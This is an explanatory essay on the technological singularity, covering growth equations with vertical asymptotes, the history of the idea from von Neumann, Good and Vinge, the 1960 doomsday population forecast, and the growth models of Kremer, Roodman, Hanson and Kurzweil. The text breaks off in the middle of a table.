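# The singularity as a vertical rise in machine intelligence, and what could come after it

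## What it means for a curve of machine intelligence to go vertical

The technological singularity is a hypothetical stage in history when machines become better than people at intellectual work, including designing machines, and technology then changes faster than people can follow or steer. The idea goes back to mathematicians of the 1950s and 1960s. Science-fiction writers and computer scientists spread it in the 1980s and 1990s, and rapid progress in artificial intelligence (AI) in the 2020s turned it from speculation about a distant future into an argument about the next few years.

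The singularity is usually drawn as a graph of machine intelligence over time, with a line that is nearly flat for most of history and then bends upwards until it is vertical. The graph combines three claims: that growth becomes very fast, that it becomes infinite at some date, and that nobody can know what comes after that date. A person can accept any one of these and reject the other two, and people who argue about the singularity are often defending different ones.

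### Three curves that people call vertical

In a steep but ordinary rise, the slope is large but finite everywhere, and the curve has a value at every later date. Exponential growth, which has a constant doubling time, is the standard example. On a plot of 2^t over ten units of time, with a vertical axis that runs up to 1,000, the line stays in the bottom 4 per cent for the first five units and later seems to turn vertical, even though the quantity doubles in every unit of time throughout.

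In a sudden jump, by contrast, the curve rises to a much higher level in a time too short to show on the graph. I. J. Good, a British statistician who worked on wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing, expected something like this. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) guessed that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it came near a "critical size", so the world would pass very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many superb ones. He wanted more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, because that would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. Part of his guess now looks wrong, since AI systems reached a mass market long before anyone could call them superhuman in every field. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, also doubt that the rise would come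 in a single step. They argue that if AI progress keeps accelerating past the human level, a series of upheavals in different fields is more likely.

Finally, a curve can have a vertical asymptote at a date t*. It rises past every finite level as it approaches t*, and it has no value at t* itself. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses "singular growth" for any growth that has one.

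### The growth equation

The shape depends on how strongly the growing thing feeds its own growth. Let A stand for the level of machine intelligence and dA/dt for the speed at which A rises. Economists and AI forecasters often start from

dA/dt = kA^p

where the constant k sets the pace and the power p, the growth exponent, sets the strength of the feedback. Each time A doubles, the speed of growth multiplies by 2^p.

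When p is below 1, every doubling takes longer than the one before. With p = 0, the speed never changes and the graph is a straight line. With p = ½, the curve is a quadratic, which bends upwards forever while its percentage growth keeps falling. With a negative p, the curve rises more slowly than a straight line.

When p equals 1, doubling A exactly doubles the speed at which A grows. The doubling time stays constant, and the solution is the exponential A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting level. This curve does not reach infinity at any finite date.

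When p is above 1, every doubling takes less time than the one before, shorter each time by the same factor, 2^(p−1). Times that shrink by a constant factor add up to a finite total, as ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on add up to 1. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit in before a finite date, which Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, give in a form equivalent to

t* = 1 / ((p − 1) k A₀^(p−1))

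That date depends heavily on p. With p = 2, it arrives after twice the first doubling time. With p = 1.01, it still arrives, but after about 145 times the first doubling time, and an observer would have trouble telling the curve from an exponential until late in the process.

In this equation, any growth faster than exponential has a vertical asymptote. Ord points out that this comes from using a power of A, and that other feedback rules behave differently. Suppose that dA/dt = A log A, which might hold if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of AI researchers grew. The doubling times then shrink roughly as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, a series with no finite sum. Growth is super-exponential, because it overtakes every exponential, but A stays finite at every date. In general, there is a vertical asymptote if and only if the times taken by each small gain in A, from the starting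 level to infinity, add up to a finite total.

An analyst could mistake accelerating growth for a singularity. Ord notes that if some measure of AI grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after, and the pattern continued, it would grow as e^(0.05t²), which is very fast but finite at every date. Genewein and colleagues rightly observe that people now use "singularity" for the outcome of any rapid take-off, even when the mathematics contains no such point. They add that only hyperbolic growth, such as 1/(t* − t), produces a real singularity. That is slightly too narrow, since growth under the rule dA/dt = e^A also reaches infinity at a finite date, and its curve is not a hyperbola.

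### Why the hyperbola looks slow until the end

With p = 2, k = 1/10 and a starting level of 1, the growth equation gives A = 10/(10 − t), a hyperbola with its asymptote at t = 10. Here it is beside an exponential that starts from the same level.

| t | Exponential, 2^t | Hyperbola, 10/(10 − t) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 2 |
| 9 | 512 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 955 | 100 |
| 9.99 | 1,017 | 1,000 |
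| 9.999 | 1,023 | 10,000 |

The exponential is higher than the hyperbola for almost the whole time, and at t = 9 it is 51 times as high. If each unit of t is a year, the hyperbola takes 5 years to double, then 2½, then 1¼. It overtakes the exponential at about t = 9.990, less than four days before the end at t = 10, and passes 10,000 about nine hours before the end. Its dramatic rise all happens in the last week.

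The hyperbola is the only curve in the table that goes to infinity, but it doubles only once in the first five years, so an observer at t = 5 could reasonably call it sluggish. A curve's steepness is therefore poor evidence for or against an asymptote. Better evidence is whether the doubling times shrink, and by how much.

Early on, a rising pace of improvement is hard to tell from a steady one, even with perfect records. Li and colleagues calculated how many separate improvements an ideal observer would need to see to tell them apart. This observer knows the exact date of each improvement, the starting pace and the size of the possible speed-up. If every improvement raises A by 10 per cent and p is 1.39, a value they borrow for illustration, their formula gives about 29 improvements for a 5 per cent chance of error in either direction. By then A has grown sixteenfold. Real observers would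 need more, because they see product releases and papers at irregular intervals and do not know the starting pace.

### The two axes

Plotting 2^t on a logarithmic vertical axis removes its apparent wall. On this axis, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. An exponential multiplies by the same factor in every unit of time, so it becomes a straight line. The hyperbola still bends upwards and goes vertical at t = 10. But the curve for A log A also bends upwards, and it never goes vertical. An upward bend on a logarithmic chart therefore shows that growth is faster than exponential, but not whether the curve has a vertical asymptote.

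All of this assumes that A is a number, as it is for populations or money. Intelligence has no agreed unit, and Ord distinguishes two gaps in what people know about it. First, researchers disagree about what to measure. Some have in mind the range of tasks a system can do, and others how efficiently it learns new ones. Second, even if everyone agreed on a ranking of systems from least to most intelligent, the ranking would not show how far apart they are.

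The statement that machine intelligence "grows exponentially" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies the scale. In chess, for example, players and programs have Elo ratings, and a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one of beating the opponent. If a program gained 400 points every decade, its rating would rise in a straight line, while its odds against a fixed opponent would grow exponentially.

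A vertical asymptote remains on a logarithmic scale, because if A rises past every finite level before t*, so does the logarithm of A. But it can disappear when the same progress is measured on a scale with a maximum. For example, a machine's average time between mistakes would become infinite when its accuracy reached 100 per cent, but nothing else about the machine need be infinite.

Hardly anybody who works with these models expects a real quantity to reach infinity, and Ord is not sure that anyone does. Populations that grow exponentially flatten out as they become crowded, so their full growth curve is an S. Genewein and colleagues expect hyperbolic growth to flatten too in any finite system, though nobody knows at what level of capability this would start for AI. A hyperbola could still accurately describe an enormous rise in capability for a short time. t* is then best read as the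 date before which some limit missing from the equation, perhaps in chips, data, energy or the time experiments take, has to slow the growth.

### Where the word came from

The earliest known use of "singularity" to describe technological change comes from John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician and computing pioneer. The only record of it is one sentence in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary by a fellow mathematician and friend of 25 years. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue. Ulam gave no date and did not mention intelligent machines.

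In mathematics, "essential singularity" has a strict meaning that does not fit a curve going vertical. The point where a hyperbola goes to infinity is called a pole. Near an essential singularity, a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite. Perhaps von Neumann chose the word "essential" with care, or perhaps Ulam supplied it.

Good brought intelligent machines into the discussion with a 1959 lecture. He argued that once a machine is good enough, at a cost of perhaps 100 million dollars, its owners can put it to work designing a better one, and an "explosion" follows. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, usually dated 1965) gives the famous version of the argument. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human being in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine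 could design better machines than people can, those could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Given the definition, the first steps of Good's argument are hard to fault, but they don't determine the value of p. Each machine might improve on the last by a smaller and smaller margin, or take longer and longer to do it, and then the feedback would continue without producing an explosion. Good gave a reason to expect feedback from machines to machine design, which writers now call recursive self-improvement. Whether that feedback is strong enough for exponential growth, or for something faster, depends on facts about research that don't follow from the definition.

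Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, applied the word "singularity" to machine intelligence. By his own later account, he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He published the idea in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, and that column is the earliest citation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. In it Vinge compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", and complained that it made realistic stories about the far future impossible to write. Ten years later he gave a fuller statement at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, named four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that become aware, networks that become aware together with their users, close links between people and computers, and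 improvements to human biology. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge thought that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. He also called the event an "exponential runaway", although an exponential has no mathematical singularity. This is a smaller mistake than it seems, because he used the word to mean the point at which minds greater than ours control events and people must therefore discard their old models of the world. That is a claim about knowledge, and it could be true on a curve of almost any shape.

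### Singularity and event horizon

Vinge's comparison with a black hole brought two ideas from physics into the discussion, the singularity and the event horizon. Later writers have often swapped them, although in physics they are different things in different places.

A spacetime singularity is a breakdown of space and time themselves. In the most widely accepted approach, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) sets out, a singularity is marked by a path that would end for a traveller after a finite time, with no possible continuation. Many physicists take this as a sign that general relativity, which predicts such paths, fails there. The forecaster's t* is similar in that it is also a point where a model fails.

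An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing, not even light, can escape. For a black hole with the mass of the Sun, it lies about three kilometres from the centre. An observer at a safe distance would see a falling traveller slow down and seem to freeze just above it. The traveller's own clock would run normally, and she could not detect the crossing by any measurement made on the spot, but no signal she sent afterwards could reach the outside.

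The old equations for a black hole contained an infinity at the horizon. Ord recounts that physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from the choice of coordinates and that a better choice removes it. The horizon is therefore only a limit on what outsiders can see. No choice of coordinates removes the singularity at the centre, where the description fails altogether. Vinge took his image from the centre, but a future that people living before it cannot see into is much closer to a horizon.

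### Yudkowsky's three schools

By 2007 the word "singularity" had so many uses that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted them into three schools in an essay for the institute (2007). He gave each school a core claim and a strong claim.

*Accelerating change* is the school of thought associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Its core claim is that technological change speeds up because new technology helps create more technology, while people intuitively expect the next few decades to bring roughly as much change as the last few. Its strong claim is that technology follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, and that forecasters can therefore predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive.

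Vinge's school, *event horizon*, holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that the future will become different in kind once technology improves on them. The strong form of this claim is that such a future is absolutely unpredictable, because nobody can work out what a smarter mind will do without being as smart.

The *intelligence explosion* school, which includes Good and Yudkowsky, holds that minds able to improve minds create a feedback loop. The strong version of the claim is that this loop works like a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence rises to superintelligence before physical limits stop it.

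Yudkowsky complained that people mixed these schools together. Their core claims support one another, but their strong claims conflict. Suppose someone describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The event-horizon school says that period can't be predicted. The intelligence-explosion school says machines will have taken over the research by then, so progress will be much faster than the old human pace that the forecaster assumes.

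None of the three schools' claims requires a vertical asymptote. Kurzweil's curves are mostly exponentials, and Vinge's claim is about what people can know. Even the chain reaction grows only exponentially if each link takes the same amount of time. It would reach infinity at a particular date only if the links got shorter fast enough for their total duration to be finite.

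## The population equation that reached infinity on 13 November 2026

The most famous forecast of a vertical asymptote was about human population. In November 1960, *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois. They had found a hyperbola that closely matched two thousand years of world population and went to infinity on that Friday. The day has passed, with about 8.3 billion people alive, so this is a rare chance to compare a predicted singularity with what happened.

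### The formula and its far side

The authors gathered 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and left out any that they suspected of being copies of others. They assumed that the percentage growth rate rises with the population, and looked for the curve of that kind with the smallest squared errors. The result was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. In the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p, this corresponds to a growth exponent p of about 2.01. The curve is therefore almost exactly the plain hyperbola, and each doubling takes about half of the time that is left. It typically missed the historical estimates by about 7 per cent. The margin of error on the date was five and a half years either way, so the choice of a Friday the thirteenth was presumably a joke.

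The authors checked their forecast by asking how early someone could have made it. They calculated that, with the population figures available at the time, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also ran the formula backwards. It gives a believable 200,000 people a million years ago, but it gives a population of one about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The authors knew this and said their assumption loses its meaning when people are too scattered to communicate.

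Here are the formula's values beside the actual population. The economist Michael Kremer compiled the actual figures up to 1990 and went on to test the idea behind the formula in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993).

| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 |
| 2000 | 6.88 | about 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | about 7.8 |

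For thirty years the formula's population estimates were too low. By 2000 its estimate was about 13 per cent too high, and by 2020 it was more than three times the actual population. One day before it reaches infinity, the formula gives 62 trillion people, or roughly one for every two square metres of land.

At the asymptote, the formula divides by zero. After it, the quantity in brackets is negative, and a negative number raised to the power 0.99 has no real value. Rounding the power to 1 gives an impossible population of minus 179 billion one year later. The equation therefore never described a world after doomsday, whereas an event horizon hides something that exists.

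### Why more people could mean faster growth

Biologists usually expect crowding to slow a population's growth, as it does with fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different because they can communicate. Animals that can't communicate mostly compete with one another, whereas people form coalitions, until the whole species is in effect one player in a game against nature. A bigger coalition plays better, so growth speeds up as numbers rise. This is more an analogy than an explanation, since it leaves open what the bigger coalition does better.

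Kremer's answer was that it has more ideas. His model makes two assumptions. First, each person has the same chance of inventing something, and everybody can use an invention without using it up. Twice as many people therefore improve technology twice as fast, in percentage terms. Second, for most of history people had more children whenever they had food to spare, so technology set the size of the population. How many more people an advance supports depends on how scarce land is. If land accounts for a third of output, which Kremer considers a generous estimate, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 3 per cent more people at the same standard of living.

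Together these assumptions make a loop in which more people have more ideas, and the better technology that results feeds more people. The percentage growth rate of the population is then proportional to the population, so p equals 2. Kremer had thus derived the hyperbola of 1960 from fairly ordinary economics.

Kremer first tested the model on estimates of world population going back a million years. Across 37 periods, the yearly growth rate rose by about half a percentage point for every extra billion people, and the line passed close to zero, as the model requires. When he estimated the power p from the data, he got values from about 1.9 to 2.4, all well within the range that produces a singularity. The oldest population figures are very rough, but he points out that growth was so slow then that even large proportional errors are tiny in absolute terms.

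His other test compared the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, which rising seas cut off from one another when the ice age ended, around 10,000 BC. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have developed more technology. By 1500, the Old World had nearly five people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.03. The Tasmanians had no boomerangs and no longer made the bone tools their ancestors had. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. The regions ranked in exactly the same order by technology as by land area, which would happen by chance once in 120 times.

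That last number may be weak evidence, because there are only five regions and they also differed in climate, crops and animals. The fit is also loose in places. When Kremer set his equation to match the Old World, it gave the Americas only about a sixth of their actual population density. But the test does not depend on modern growth, and it makes the link between population size and ideas harder to dismiss as an accident of curve fitting.

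### What critics and authors said at the time

In 1960, TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* described von Foerster as the latest person to foretell the extinction of the human race, and one who used scholarly equations to do it. *Science* printed several letters about von Foerster's article in 1961. According to International Business Times UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), critics objected that the model took too little account of practical limits on how fast a human population can grow.

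Eighteen months before the asymptote, the formula requires the population to double in nine months, the length of a pregnancy, and then to double again even faster. People can't reproduce that fast however much food they have, so the hyperbola had to fail before 2026.

The article's subtitle made the infinity conditional on population growing as it had for the previous two thousand years, and the authors had not really predicted that it would. One of their replies, listed under 1962 by Umpleby in *Papers on World Population*, is titled "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". A projection is a calculation of what would happen if a pattern continued, whether or not it is likely to.

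They also wanted to break the pattern. They expected technology to keep feeding everybody, and thought the danger was a shortage of room. Their remedy was a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold the population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or a little over two children per family. They admitted it would be extraordinarily difficult to set up.

### How the real curve fell away

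The birth rate is now slightly under half of what it was in 1960, according to International Business Times UK, although no worldwide peoplo-stat caused the fall.

World population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968, faster than the formula required at the time, about 1.7 per cent. But the formula is a hyperbola, so the growth rate it required kept rising, to 2.7 per cent in 1990, 3.7 per cent in 2000 and 14 per cent in 2020. Actual growth slowed to about half its peak.

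The failure took decades to show in the head count, because the population had been ahead of the forecast. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby, who followed the forecast for years, published an article called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". International Business Times UK reports that the population fell behind the forecast in about 1993, while Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, has it still ahead in 1994. Until then the forecast was doing well by head count, although the growth rate had started falling about a quarter of a century earlier.

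Kremer's fuller model explains why population growth slowed. Technology speeds up as the population grows, but families can only grow so fast, so eventually technology pulls ahead and people become richer. Rising incomes lead people to have more children when they are poor but fewer once they are better off, for example because their time is worth more and they spend more on education. Prosperity then slows population growth without famine or collapse.

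This account is convincing, but it came 25 years after the peak, so it didn't predict the slowdown. Even then, the slowdown was hard to detect in Kremer's own statistics. When he gave more weight to longer periods, as he thought right, a standard test found little evidence that the old relationship had broken down after 1970, though the test did find a break without the weights.

### World output as the growing quantity

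Researchers kept looking for asymptotes after births slowed. If people have fewer children but produce more, economic output may be a better measure than population of the capacity to invent things. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette (2000) found that both population and economic output were compatible with a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years.

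The most careful attempt is David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy. It uses estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BC to 2019. Over that time, gross world product rose from $1.6 billion to about $74 trillion in 1990 dollars. Much of the early data comes from a population atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who jokingly admitted that they occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

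Roodman added chance to the equation, so that each run of the model produces a different history, with different plagues and inventions. He hoped this would make the infinity avoidable, but in runs starting from 2019, the probability that no explosion ever came was about 1 in 10^69. The median date of the explosion was 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way.

That last figure is reliable only if the model has the right form, and Roodman's own check suggests that it does not quite. He fitted the model to the data before a given date, used it to predict the next value, and compared the prediction with history. World output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than 90% of the model's simulated values, while the four values since 1990 were all low compared with the simulations. So growth in the nineteenth century was faster than the earlier pattern implied, and recent growth has been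 slower and steadier. Neither error is evidence for an explosion in 2047 in particular.

Roodman uses a simple example to show why such a model explodes. Suppose an economy uses one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology to make one unit of output. In one generation it doubles all four. Doubling the workers, machines and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, to 4. If the economy reinvests at the same rate, each input grows by 4 units in the next generation, from 2 to 6. Because the inputs have tripled, output rises ninefold, to 36. Growth accelerates because better technology makes all the other inputs more productive. Most textbook models avoid this by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever the economy spends on research.

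In the same example, output becomes enormous but stays finite at every date if each step lasts a generation. It reaches infinity only if the steps become infinitely short. Roodman therefore takes the asymptote as a sign of instability rather than a forecast of when output will become infinite. When he added natural resources that the economy could exhaust, the model produced a collapse instead of an explosion.

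### Hanson's jumps between exponentials

Growth that came in jumps would explain the poor match around the industrial revolution. The economist Robin Hanson proposed such a history two decades before Roodman, in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998). He described the past two million years as a series of exponentials, each with its own constant doubling time, rather than as one accelerating curve. Each new way of growing starts small inside the old economy and eventually dominates it.

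| Growth mode | Doubling time of world output |
| --- | --- |
| Hunting | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years |

The figures come from the 2000 revision of Hanson's preferred model. The last is a growth rate that he thought the economy was still approaching. At the time, output was doubling about every 15 years.

On average this model missed the data by 1.7 per cent, against 10 per cent for the best hyperbola. Some of that advantage comes from having more adjustable constants. But another problem with the best hyperbola is that it went to infinity in 2004. Including the other forecasts, similar curves have put the asymptote in 2004, 2026, 2047 and 2052, depending on the data and the method.

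Hanson then asked what would happen if growth jumped once more. Farming and industry each doubled more than a hundred times as fast as the mode before. If the next mode sped up by a similar factor, the world economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. He thought such a change was likely within a century, and that computers replacing most human labour could cause it. In his illustration, the new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, and within six years the economy grows by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

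The precision of "1.3 to 2.3 weeks" is misleading. A simpler version of the model, which fits nearly as well, gives doubling times from about two and a half weeks to four years. In a later essay, *The Great Cycle Rule*, Hanson rounds the three historical doubling times to a quarter of a million years, a thousand years and fifteen years. If the fifteen-year doubling time shrank by the same factor as in either earlier jump, the new one would be three to twelve weeks. The economy has not moved towards the 6.3 years in the table. By Roodman's figures, world output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019.

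Still, the general idea does not depend on these details. Growth could become drastically faster without going to infinity, provided that the jumps eventually stop. If they never stopped, and every mode lasted for about the same number of doublings and was a hundred times faster than the one before, the durations would shrink so quickly that infinitely many modes would fit before a finite date, and growth would again have an asymptote there. Hanson thinks that physical limits would end the series after a few decades at most.

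### Machines have no birth rate

The doomsday equation failed because richer people chose to have fewer children. AI systems have no obvious equivalent. Their number depends on chips and electricity, and a company that earns more from AI can buy more of both. A copy of a program also doesn't need twenty years of upbringing before it can do research. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that falling birth rates interrupted the old acceleration, and that AI could restart it by letting capital do the work of people. The equation's failure is therefore not evidence that machine intelligence cannot grow hyperbolically.

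Replacing people with machines may not repair the whole loop, because the other half of Kremer's loop, from people to ideas, has also departed from his simplest model. The world has about six times as many people as in 1875, so the model implies that technology should be improving about six times as fast. Yet income per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years, as Davidson notes. One likely reason is that new ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out, and machines would face that problem too.

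Growth can still reach an asymptote when ideas get harder to find. Kremer worked out a case in which each invention adds a fixed amount to technology, so its percentage effect keeps shrinking. For the farming world, p still came to about 1.67, because each improvement fed so many additional people. For AI, the equivalent question is whether each advance adds enough research capacity to make up for the growing difficulty of the next one. The population record can't be used to answer this, because the number of researchers added by better technology depended on land and families.

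## Kurzweil's chart of accelerating change, and why every year can look like the edge

Ray Kurzweil's best-known chart tracks how quickly one great change has followed another, from the origin of life to the personal computer. Such changes are harder to count than population or output. The chart, titled "Countdown to Singularity", appears in Kurzweil (2005), *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*.

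Each point on the chart is a milestone. Its horizontal position shows how many years ago the milestone happened, and its height shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic. The first complex cells came two billion years after the first life, while the World Wide Web came fourteen years after the personal computer. The points in between, such as the first mammals, agriculture, writing and the telephone, lie close to a straight line.

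Kurzweil acknowledged that he chose the milestones himself. To show that the line did not depend on his choice, he drew a second chart from fifteen lists of key events, including those of the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the astronomer Carl Sagan. It has the same line, only thicker. But the lists are not independent, because one of them, made by the physicist Theodore Modis, is an average of thirteen of the others.

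The lists may also share a bias, because people divide the recent past more finely than the distant past. Suppose an author picked one milestone from 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from 10. The gaps would be 9,000, 900 and 90 years, and the points would form a straight line whatever had happened. Korotayev, in *How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?*, accepts that this bias could produce such a pattern, but concludes that real acceleration explains most of it. Some of the acceleration is surely real, since far more changed between 1900 and 2000 than between 8000 and 7900 BC, but the chart is a poor guide to how much of it is real.

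### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil explains the line with the law he proposes in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He argues that evolution speeds up because it uses the results of each stage to build the next, and that technology continues the process that biology began. When a technology becomes cheaper and more useful, it also attracts more money and people, which speeds it up further. Each method eventually reaches its limits, and then another replaces it.

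Kurzweil's main evidence is computing. The computing speed a dollar could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Five successive technologies, from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits, sustained this growth. The record is striking, but it is a "law" only in a loose sense, since nothing guarantees that a new method will turn up whenever an old one reaches its limit.

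He also estimated that the overall pace of progress was doubling every decade. On that estimate, progress in the twenty-first century would be twice as fast as in the year 2000 during the first decade, four times as fast during the second, and 1,024 times as fast during the tenth. This adds up to his figure of about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000.

Kurzweil expects a computer to pass for a human in conversation in 2029 and the singularity to arrive in 2045. He defines the singularity as a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he reached 2045 largely by extending the trend in computer hardware and guessing how much machine computation it would take to greatly disrupt society. 2045 is therefore the year the curve crosses a chosen level, and the curve continues after that.

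Kurzweil kept both dates in his 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*. He expects AI to exceed human intelligence by the end of this decade, and people to enhance their own intelligence a millionfold by 2045 by connecting their brains to it. On Science Friday, he traced the 2029 forecast back to 1999. In an interview quoted by ZME Science, he said his standard is now the ability of the most skilled humans in each field. He allowed a few extra years for things like Oscar-winning screenplays, and called the date conservative.

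### A model with no asymptote

Kurzweil knew which equations go to infinity and chose others. In the book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), he starts with W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Computer power is proportional to W, and W grows in proportion to computer power, so W grows exponentially. He then adds the resources that people put into computing, which also grow exponentially. With N for resources and c for a constant, this gives

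dW/dt = cNW

The percentage growth rate of W is now proportional to N, so it rises exponentially too, and W grows double-exponentially. For example, a quantity that starts at 10 and doubles its number of zeros every decade reaches 100 after ten years, 10,000 after twenty, 100 million after thirty and 10^16 after forty.

In the appendix, Kurzweil also derives this kind of growth from the value of networks. If a network has n users and its value to each is proportional to log n, its total value is proportional to n log n. Kurzweil applies this to knowledge and gets a growth law that is essentially dA/dt = kA log A, Ord's example of super-exponential growth without an asymptote. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, proposed that a network's value grows as n², which would make p equal to 2 in the growth equation and produce a vertical asymptote. Kurzweil thought Metcalfe's rule overstated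 the value of networks, because when the internet doubles in size, its value to each user rises but does not double.

In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, Kurzweil explained why he avoided the asymptote. According to Ord, Kurzweil thought double-exponential growth was already visible in the long-run data, and he could not see how to get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

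The argument from a finite world rules out a literal infinity, but it also rules out a double exponential that continues forever, so it proves less than he wanted. The book's *Epilogue* (2005) puts the capacity of the universe at about 10^90 calculations per second. The quantity in the example above, which began at 10, would pass that limit in about 65 years.

### The chart extended to the present

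Kevin Drum, a political blogger who accepted most of Kurzweil's case, noticed that the chart stopped about thirty years before the book came out. He extended the line to the previous month in *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005) and found that major inventions should be arriving about a week apart.

His absurd result follows from the axes. The line has a slope of about one, so the wait after each milestone is roughly a fixed fraction of its age. The wait is thousands of years for something that happened 10,000 years ago, a week or so for something that happened last month, and zero for something that happens today. Because the chart measures age back from the present, the wait always shrinks to zero at the present, whenever the chart is drawn.

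Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, turned this into a general objection in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, which he first published in 2006. Someone who drew the chart in 1800 would have measured ages back from 1800, and would have concluded that the singularity was happening then. (Kelly imagines Benjamin Franklin doing this, although Franklin died in 1790.)

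Kurzweil replied to Drum that nobody can validly extend this kind of chart, since a logarithmic axis of years before the present cannot show future dates. He had meant only to show that change had sped up in the past. That is a fair defence of the chart as history, but the word "Countdown" in the title implies a future event, which the chart cannot predict.

There is a way to get a date from such milestones without assuming it. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, took the 28 milestones that Modis had compiled from the lists, converted each wait into a rate, and looked for the end date that fitted best. The answer was

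milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

This is a hyperbola, with each wait about half as long as the time left. Kurzweil calls the acceleration exponential, but a pace that doubles every decade matches the hyperbola only around the time he was writing. On the hyperbola, the pace in 2005 would take 12 years to double, and a thousand years earlier there would be one milestone every 500 years. If the pace had always doubled every decade, it would have been about 10^30 times slower a thousand years earlier than in 2005.

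The fit looks almost perfect, with an R² of 0.999, where 1 is exact. But the waits come from the same dates as the ages, so a close match is less impressive than it would be between independent measurements. The forecast also looks doubtful. The formula implies a milestone on the scale of the Industrial Revolution every 12 years in 2005 and every 18 months in 2026. Modis, in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, looked for the milestones that even an exponential trend would have produced in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and found none. The forecast's record depends on which events are listed as milestones, so counting the AI of the 2020s as one or more would improve it. Korotayev himself expects the pace of change to start slowing around 2029.

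Still, Kelly's objection applies less to a fitted date, because that date need not depend on when the observer lives. Von Foerster and his colleagues had made this point about population, using Charlemagne and Napoleon as examples. Scott Alexander's essay, which appears in Slate Star Codex Abridged as *1960*, extends it to economic growth and to forecasters as early as the ancient Egyptians.

### Why an exponential always seems to bend now

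Kelly's objection works much better against exponentials. Kurzweil calls the bend where an exponential seems to turn upwards the "knee of the curve", and in 2005 he wrote that technology was just reaching it. But the position of the bend depends on where the graph stops. The three graphs below show 2^t, each with a vertical axis just tall enough for its last value.

| Graph ends at | Top of the axis | Curve reaches a tenth of the full height at | Height of the value at t = 10, if the graph is a metre tall |
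| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| t = 10 | 1,024 | t = 6.7 | 1 metre |
| t = 20 | about 1 million | t = 16.7 | 1 millimetre |
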